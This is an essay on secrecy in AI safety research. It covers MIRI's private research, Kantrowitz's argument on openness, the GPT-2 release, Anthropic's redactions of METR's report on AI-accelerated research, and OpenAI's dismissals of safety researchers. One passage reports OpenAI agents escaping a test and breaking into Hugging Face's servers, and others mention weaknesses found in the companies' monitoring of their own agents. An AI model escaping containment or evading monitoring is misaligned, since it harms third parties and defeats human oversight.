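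Outside critics did correct MIRI on decision theory, where it had published its work. In 2019 academic philosophers wrote two analyses of functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. A reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors thought the philosophers' criticisms of the theory were mistaken, but was convinced by their point that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking.

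### Ideas that were already published

Millidge often found that supposedly hazardous ideas were already in print, and thought alignment researchers underestimate how thoroughly capabilities researchers have explored simple ideas. Far more people work on capabilities, and they build on one another's results and get clearer answers from experiments. Alignment researchers often think about systems that don't exist yet, so a bad idea can seem plausible for much longer.

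An apparent gap in the literature is weak evidence that an idea is new, because academics can rarely publish a paper saying that something didn't work. Millidge suspects that many gaps are "dead-zones of failed PhD projects". Open science has this problem too, since a researcher who read every published paper still wouldn't find those projects. They would have to ask people who work in the area, which a secrecy rule usually forbids.

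Millidge's sample may be unrepresentative, because Millidge could tell whether a secret idea was old only after someone revealed it, and people may have guarded the truly new ones more closely. If one secret idea in 50 were extremely dangerous, a careful organization might want to keep all 50 private for a while, but it would have to consider the outside criticism and corrections it was losing on the other 49.

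Millidge also argues that most progress comes from people nobody would have picked in advance. AlexNet, an image-recognition system published in 2012, helped start the boom in deep learning. If only the experts of that time had had access to later advances, almost everyone who has since contributed would have stayed out of the field. A defender of secrecy could fairly reply that slower progress in deep learning capabilities would have been welcome, but restricting alignment research to today's experts would slow it down in the same way.

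According to Millidge, worries about information hazards have sometimes discouraged people from sharing even published machine learning papers. This left alignment researchers less informed without keeping anything secret.

### The five costs MIRI listed

MIRI knew it would lose some outside help. When Nate Soares announced its secrecy rule in 2018, he listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge how well it worked with them.
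- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether MIRI's work deserved support, so raising money would be harder.
- Keeping research private would have social costs and create extra administrative work.

Soares said MIRI would work hard to offset some of the damage to recruitment. He was not very worried that secrecy would slow researchers elsewhere, because he thought MIRI's early results were of little use to them. He expected MIRI to bear the other three drawbacks, including the loss of feedback, "in full".

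Lost feedback is harder to notice than the other harms of secrecy. An organization can see that it is short of money or recruits, but it can't distinguish an error that nobody has pointed out from a correct belief.

### What became of the private research

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on its new research directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI spent about $17 million in total from 2018 to 2020, and these projects were its largest focus.

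Soares was unsure whether the research had fallen short because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Other researchers would benefit from knowing, since the work is worth trying again if MIRI carried out a good theory badly, but not if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not help settle the question because MIRI had not shown them the theory.

MIRI does not appear to have released the work since. Most of its other research in 2020 was also private by default, and MIRI warned that what it published was not representative of the whole. After making policy and communications its priorities, MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. Abram Demski, who lost a job there, reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). That December, a LessWrong user posted *What is MIRI currently doing*, asking what the institute had been working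 on. MIRI's website listed a 2018 workshop, some papers from 2015 and a few from 2020 and 2021. One reply explained that the work of changing strategy had made 2024 look quiet from the outside.

The failure of the private projects is weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly. MIRI published many of its Agent Foundations results and still closed the team. If 80% of such projects failed in the open and 90% failed in private, a project that failed in private would probably have failed in the open too.

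A public project leaves more for others to use when it ends, though. In 2020 MIRI's Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework for describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Anyone can still study, criticize or extend it without MIRI's help. Demski could also show funders several published pieces when applying for grants, while a researcher whose best work was private would have had less to show.

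### Donors who could not see the work

The reviewer who compared AI safety charities judged them mainly by their publications and spending. This method stopped working for MIRI in 2018, when, by the reviewer's account, MIRI published "essentially nothing" apart from a few pieces.

The reviewer thought secrecy might be necessary and did not want donors to pressure researchers into revealing something dangerous. But donors who fund anyone claiming to do important secret work will attract charlatans. The researchers might have produced nothing worth publishing, might be enjoying the idea of having exciting secrets, or might be hiding misconduct.

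One solution the reviewer considered was to let major donors read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else. If MIRI was doing this, it had not told the reviewer. Another was to rely on employees to leak evidence of wrongdoing but not hazardous ideas. A third was to fund only people of impeccable moral character, but the reviewer did not think MIRI, or many other organizations, qualified.

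The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years but decided that they could not "in good faith" do so in 2018 because of its lack of disclosure. MIRI's large budget and reserves were a further reason. The reviewer wrote the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

In 2019 MIRI told donors that progress had been slower than expected. The reviewer gave this little weight because they thought such reports differ mostly in how keen organizations are to promote themselves. Someone who replied found the admission more credible, since MIRI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. This person relied heavily on MIRI's annual reports and worried that without them, outsiders might learn only years later that the staff had long considered the research doomed. The admission turned out to be a fair warning, as MIRI later announced that the research had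 largely failed. The reviewer had already published the 2020 comparison by then, and added a note about the announcement on Christmas Day.

MIRI did not run short of money, though Soares had expected it to. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 in 2020, and MIRI said that this and other new grants had put it in an "unexpectedly good position". Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the pros and cons had changed little since earlier grants, and that a committee's combined judgements had determined the amount. Small donors could learn from this that well-informed people still supported MIRI, but not whether those people thought the private research was going well, or why.

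Secrecy made MIRI more dependent on funders who already trusted it. By late December 2020, Open Philanthropy had provided about two-thirds of the money MIRI had received that year. If Open Philanthropy's committee had misjudged MIRI's research, small donors would have struggled to notice.

MIRI later became blunter with donors. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* warned of "lots of stuff that doesn't pan out" and advised people who wanted to fund a specific, known product to give MIRI less. By then donors could at least see much of what they were funding, including a book and research on AI governance.

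### Kantrowitz's weapon of openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made the best-known general argument that secrecy preserves errors. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he argued that a democracy in a long peacetime rivalry gains more from openness than its enemies do, even though they can read its research.

Kantrowitz distinguished between "ordinary" errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political battle inside the organization, and the more powerful side usually wins. Secrecy also holds back new ideas, because inventors whose superiors aren't interested can't start by persuading people outside, as they normally would.

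Kantrowitz allowed that a new organization can work well in secret for a short time, as American scientists did in the Second World War, because people who have just come from open institutions bring good habits. But some people gradually discover that they can use secrecy to hide waste and win arguments, and others copy them.

The United States was then planning a defence against nuclear missiles, and an enemy might defeat it with decoys that looked like warheads. Kantrowitz accepted that decoy designs should stay secret, but proposed separate public research on the underlying science, done by people with no access to the secret programme. If critics were right that decoys would defeat the defence, they could then prove it in public.

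Academic cryptography was the model for this proposal. The NSA had worried that a handful of mathematicians might reveal weaknesses in codes that other countries thought were safe. Kantrowitz pointed out that this worry assumed other governments' secret agencies would miss things a small group of academics could find, and asked why the same wouldn't be true of the NSA. GCHQ's secret invention of public-key cryptography is a counterexample, but Kantrowitz could not have known about it in 1989.

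Critics have found the argument plausible but short of evidence. One sympathetic reader complained that Kantrowitz gave few examples and fewer sources, and pointed out that private companies usually develop products in secret without obvious harm. Kantrowitz had a partial answer to the second point, because he was worried about work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market. A company with a bad product eventually loses customers. MIRI's private research had none to lose, so it was closer to the government projects he had in mind.

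A biosecurity specialist raised a more serious objection. The NSA, defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency have done secret work for decades, and they don't seem to have been dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The specialist admitted that bigger budgets could have hidden a decline, but thought Kantrowitz's supporters had to show that there was one. Whether the damage from secrecy grows matters because an organization may reasonably accept constant damage for as long as the danger lasts, but if the damage keeps growing, every secret programme should have an end date.

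MIRI fits Kantrowitz's theory only partly. Its private research grew out of ideas that Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein had come up with, so it was likely to contain errors they would be reluctant to give up. Yet Soares and Yudkowsky abandoned the research within four years and said so publicly. MIRI had worked fairly openly until shortly before the research began, so Kantrowitz's exception for new secret projects might explain why it still had good habits.

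Bostrom was more cautious in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but that its longer-term effects were complex and might depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to give future generations equal weight. Kantrowitz asked how a country could make faster technical progress than its rivals, so someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could accept everything he said about errors and still oppose openness about capabilities.

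### What researchers have measured

Economists have measured how restricting access affects later research. In the early 2000s the company Celera charged for access to data on human genes that it had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Heidi Williams found that this reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20% to 30%. Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the American government placed on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. He found that the orders kept sensitive inventions out of public view but also hindered inventions that might have built on them.

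These studies support both sides. A 20% to 30% drop in follow-on work is a serious loss if the work would have led to medicines, but people who withhold a new way to train more powerful AI are hoping for that drop. Alignment research is hard to classify because the same result may lead to both kinds of follow-on work.

There is less direct evidence about errors. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues asked psychologists for the data behind 49 published papers, and found weaker evidence and more statistical errors in the papers of those who didn't share it. This doesn't prove that secrecy causes errors, since careless researchers may be less willing to let others check their work. The psychologists who didn't share had also published their conclusions and withheld only the data. Measuring the error rate in research that stays entirely private would be much harder, because someone independent would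 first have to read it.

### Whether colleagues can replace outside critics

Defenders of private research can reply that colleagues make better critics than strangers. Colleagues know the subject, have time to understand an unfinished idea, and will suffer if the project fails. Outsiders had not given MIRI much useful criticism even when its work was public. One person recalled that MIRI had prepared a stack of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly formed around them, but that hardly anyone read them or built on them. The same person had found years of MIRI's earlier research baffling until Garrabrant and Demski explained it clearly, and so did not mind waiting a few more years for MIRI to explain its newer work.

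The end of MIRI's private research is good evidence for this reply, because Soares and Yudkowsky didn't need an outsider to tell them that the work was going badly. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they reported getting feedback sooner and doing more experiments on the questions that mattered most. MIRI described the decision to abandon its main projects as the biggest change of direction to come out of this.

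The staff could see that they had too few results, but they could not tell whether the theory was wrong, and some still hoped to rescue it. An expert with different assumptions might have helped them answer that question, perhaps before 2020.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose ten colleagues each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a given error, so the chance that they all miss it is about 11%. Now suppose that 30% of errors come from an assumption that everyone in the organization shares, and that no colleague will ever notice these errors. The chance that an error survives rises to about 38%. Hiring ten more colleagues with the same assumption would reduce it only to 31%, whereas showing the work to five equally careful outsiders who don't share the assumption would reduce it to 12%.

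An organization could get much of this benefit without publishing, by showing its work to a few people who disagree with its approach but are bound to secrecy. Companies can do this fairly easily with nondisclosure agreements, while governments usually have to get outside experts security clearances first. In 2018 Soares invited outsiders who cared about the same problems to get in touch and perhaps join MIRI. People who accepted would probably have been good at spotting ordinary mistakes, but those most likely to question MIRI's assumptions had the least reason to apply.

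## Safety secrecy and trade secrecy at AI companies

MIRI lost outside feedback and some donations by keeping its research secret, and it had no product to protect. A company that sells AI models can profit from secrecy, because a better training method is most valuable while rivals don't know it. The people keeping the method private may also sincerely believe it is dangerous.

Methods for training more powerful AI are usually both trade secrets and information hazards. If one leaks, a rival can make faster progress, which shrinks the company's lead and speeds up the AI race. Because disclosure would hurt both the company and the public, the harm it would cause doesn't reveal why the company kept the method private.

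### OpenAI and GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it worried that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI said it was "not sure" that withholding the model was "the right decision today".

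Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before the announcement, so alarming headlines appeared while most academics had no way to check the claims. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the August version. Releasing the full model therefore added little danger, though OpenAI could not have known this in February.

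In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later Conjecture's chief executive, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. He concluded that his copy mattered less than whether researchers could get used to slowing down when someone raised a safety concern.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nine months, which is hard to explain if it had withheld the model to protect a product. But it never released its next model, GPT-3. Instead, it sold access from 2020, explaining that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the system. When it announced GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the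 more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

### Anthropic's reason for not publishing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It does publish a good deal of research on alignment and interpretability.

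Anthropic gives up little with this policy, since a company with no interest in safety would also keep its best training methods private. A better sign of caution is that Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained an enormous number of users. Anthropic released Claude to the public only after other companies' released models had come closer to matching it. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, so commercial advantage doesn't explain the delay well.

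Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or "is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The company's answer was to let outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

### What METR could see and what it could print

The most important test of this arrangement so far is METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewing researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

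Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. They attributed most of the increase in speed to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

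Readers can still examine an analysis of benchmark scores, which gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what METR assumed about the distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The public evidence is therefore consistent with either very little acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR was more confident partly because of evidence its readers can't see, and it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

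Anthropic let METR publish the results of informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. That analysis could be both an information hazard and a trade secret, because a rival could use it to decide where to spend its money. A government trying to predict whether the acceleration will continue would also need it.

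Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept the redactions if there would have been no report without them. But he also thought Congress should see the full version, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a House of Commons committee's request for the unredacted report. White (2026) described the redacted information as "highly commercially sensitive", said it could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a case against publishing something does not justify refusing to show it to a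 committee in private.

### The two versions of the August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic had written in August. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

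The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two. Disclosing that uncertainty would have drawn attention to the possibility that Anthropic had reached the point where its own policy called for more caution, without showing rivals how to train a model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

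Fear of helping competitors does not explain this omission well. It might have been deliberate or just careless summarizing. The public learned of it because Anthropic had shown METR the private version and then let METR describe the difference.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December

On the day White refused the committee's request, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published facts of a kind that the company had in October called commercially sensitive. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Public estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities.

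Regulators and rivals can both use the information that a highly capable model was trained with less computing power than expected. It shows regulators that a threshold like the one in California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, could miss some of the most capable models. Rivals learn that such models need less computing power than they may have assumed, though they already had good reasons to look for cheaper methods.

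The disclosure shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up a commercial secret when it sees a public reason to. But it made the company look efficient, so it's weak evidence that Anthropic would reveal something embarrassing. If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan wrote, the methods Anthropic still withholds are even more valuable to competitors and to anyone who might use them recklessly.

### The OpenAI dismissals

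In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the first press reports said that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

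OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specifics.

The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' written reasoning useful for monitoring, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.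 NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also feared the company would break a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denied.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could cost someone their job the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They worried that former colleagues would now be afraid to speak openly or consult outsiders. There had been considerable open disagreement before, with 394 OpenAI employees signing a petition in favour of pacing AI development.

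Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a written rule that colleagues routinely ignored, and OpenAI may have enforced it against people it found inconvenient. Or they may have shared something that really was dangerous. OpenAI has not shown the public how it reached its decision, whereas Conjecture, in its policy, had at least promised to show how it reached such decisions to colleagues who already knew the secret.

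Outside evaluation of OpenAI continued. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. But evaluators depend on employees who are willing to answer awkward questions, and the dismissals may have made such employees harder to find.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI already had a reputation for silencing former staff. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

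Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to cancel vested equity, which OpenAI had never carried out. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the relevant provisions and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except for those whose agreements also barred the company from criticizing them. Former employees still had to protect confidential information.

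Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them from its standard contracts. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. McCandlish later defended the METR redactions but acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

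California has since barred large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the appropriate people inside the company. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so it would not clearly protect an employee who told METR more than the company allowed.

### Four tests of motive

Outsiders can't directly observe a company's motives for secrecy, but they can look for behaviour that caution explains better than self-interest does. A company that keeps secrets out of caution should still publish safety findings that embarrass it, as long as they don't explain how to do harm. It should give someone who gains less from the secrecy a say in what stays secret, and show the full evidence to an outsider. It should also say when the secrecy will end, or at least when someone will review it.

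| Case | Did unflattering findings come out? | Who decided? | Did an outsider see the evidence? | Was there an end date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, including biases in its writing | OpenAI | Several universities studied the full model early | None in advance, but the delay lasted nine months |
| Anthropic's research speed | The conclusion did, without most of the best evidence | Anthropic | METR saw much of it | None |
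| Anthropic's training compute | The facts were mostly flattering | Anthropic | METR saw some of it | None in advance; partly disclosed in December 2026 |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Unknown | OpenAI | None publicly known | None |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | No: they were meant to prevent criticism | OpenAI | Not until the documents leaked | None: they lasted for life |

Caution about AI can't explain why OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company. Knowing that a former employee has a low opinion of OpenAI would not help anyone build a more powerful model, and the company already had separate rules protecting its technical secrets.

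Anthropic does fairly well on publishing unflattering findings. In May METR (2026) published its view that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too weak to show much about risk. In March METR reported several weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. The finding that research had doubled in speed is harder to classify, because it alarms people who worry about AI but might please investors.

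Anthropic does less well on who decides what to withhold. Even after giving six METR employees access to its internal tools, it kept the authority to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For a report on sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its review. The February report, by contrast, had no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public. Readers can't measure this kind of omission as they can visible redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

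Showing the evidence to an outsider also creates problems. METR needs the companies' cooperation for its next investigation, which gives it some reason to soften its criticisms, though those it has published suggest it doesn't soften them much. Each evaluator is also another place secrets can leak from. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

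The end date is the least useful test for training methods. A method loses its commercial value once rivals have it or something better, and by then withholding it no longer slows them down, so a cautious company and a greedy one might choose the same date. An end date would still let historians check METR's work, but it would do little for oversight if AI is shortening the time between models.

Byrne's request is more revealing, because caution gives Anthropic less reason to refuse it than commercial advantage does. Members of Parliament don't train AI models, and seeing the evidence in private would help them judge the danger. The remaining risk is a leak. By Conjecture's leak arithmetic, a dozen readers who were each 99% reliable would have an 89% chance of keeping the report secret. Three such readers, in a room without phones, would have a 97% chance. Refusing even that would suggest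 that Anthropic was mainly protecting its lead, though a company that believed a leak could be catastrophic might still refuse.

Outsiders can't apply the tests to the dismissals because they don't know what information the three researchers shared. OpenAI could let someone independent read the investigation and say whether the material was dangerous, commercially valuable or only embarrassing, without publishing any of it.
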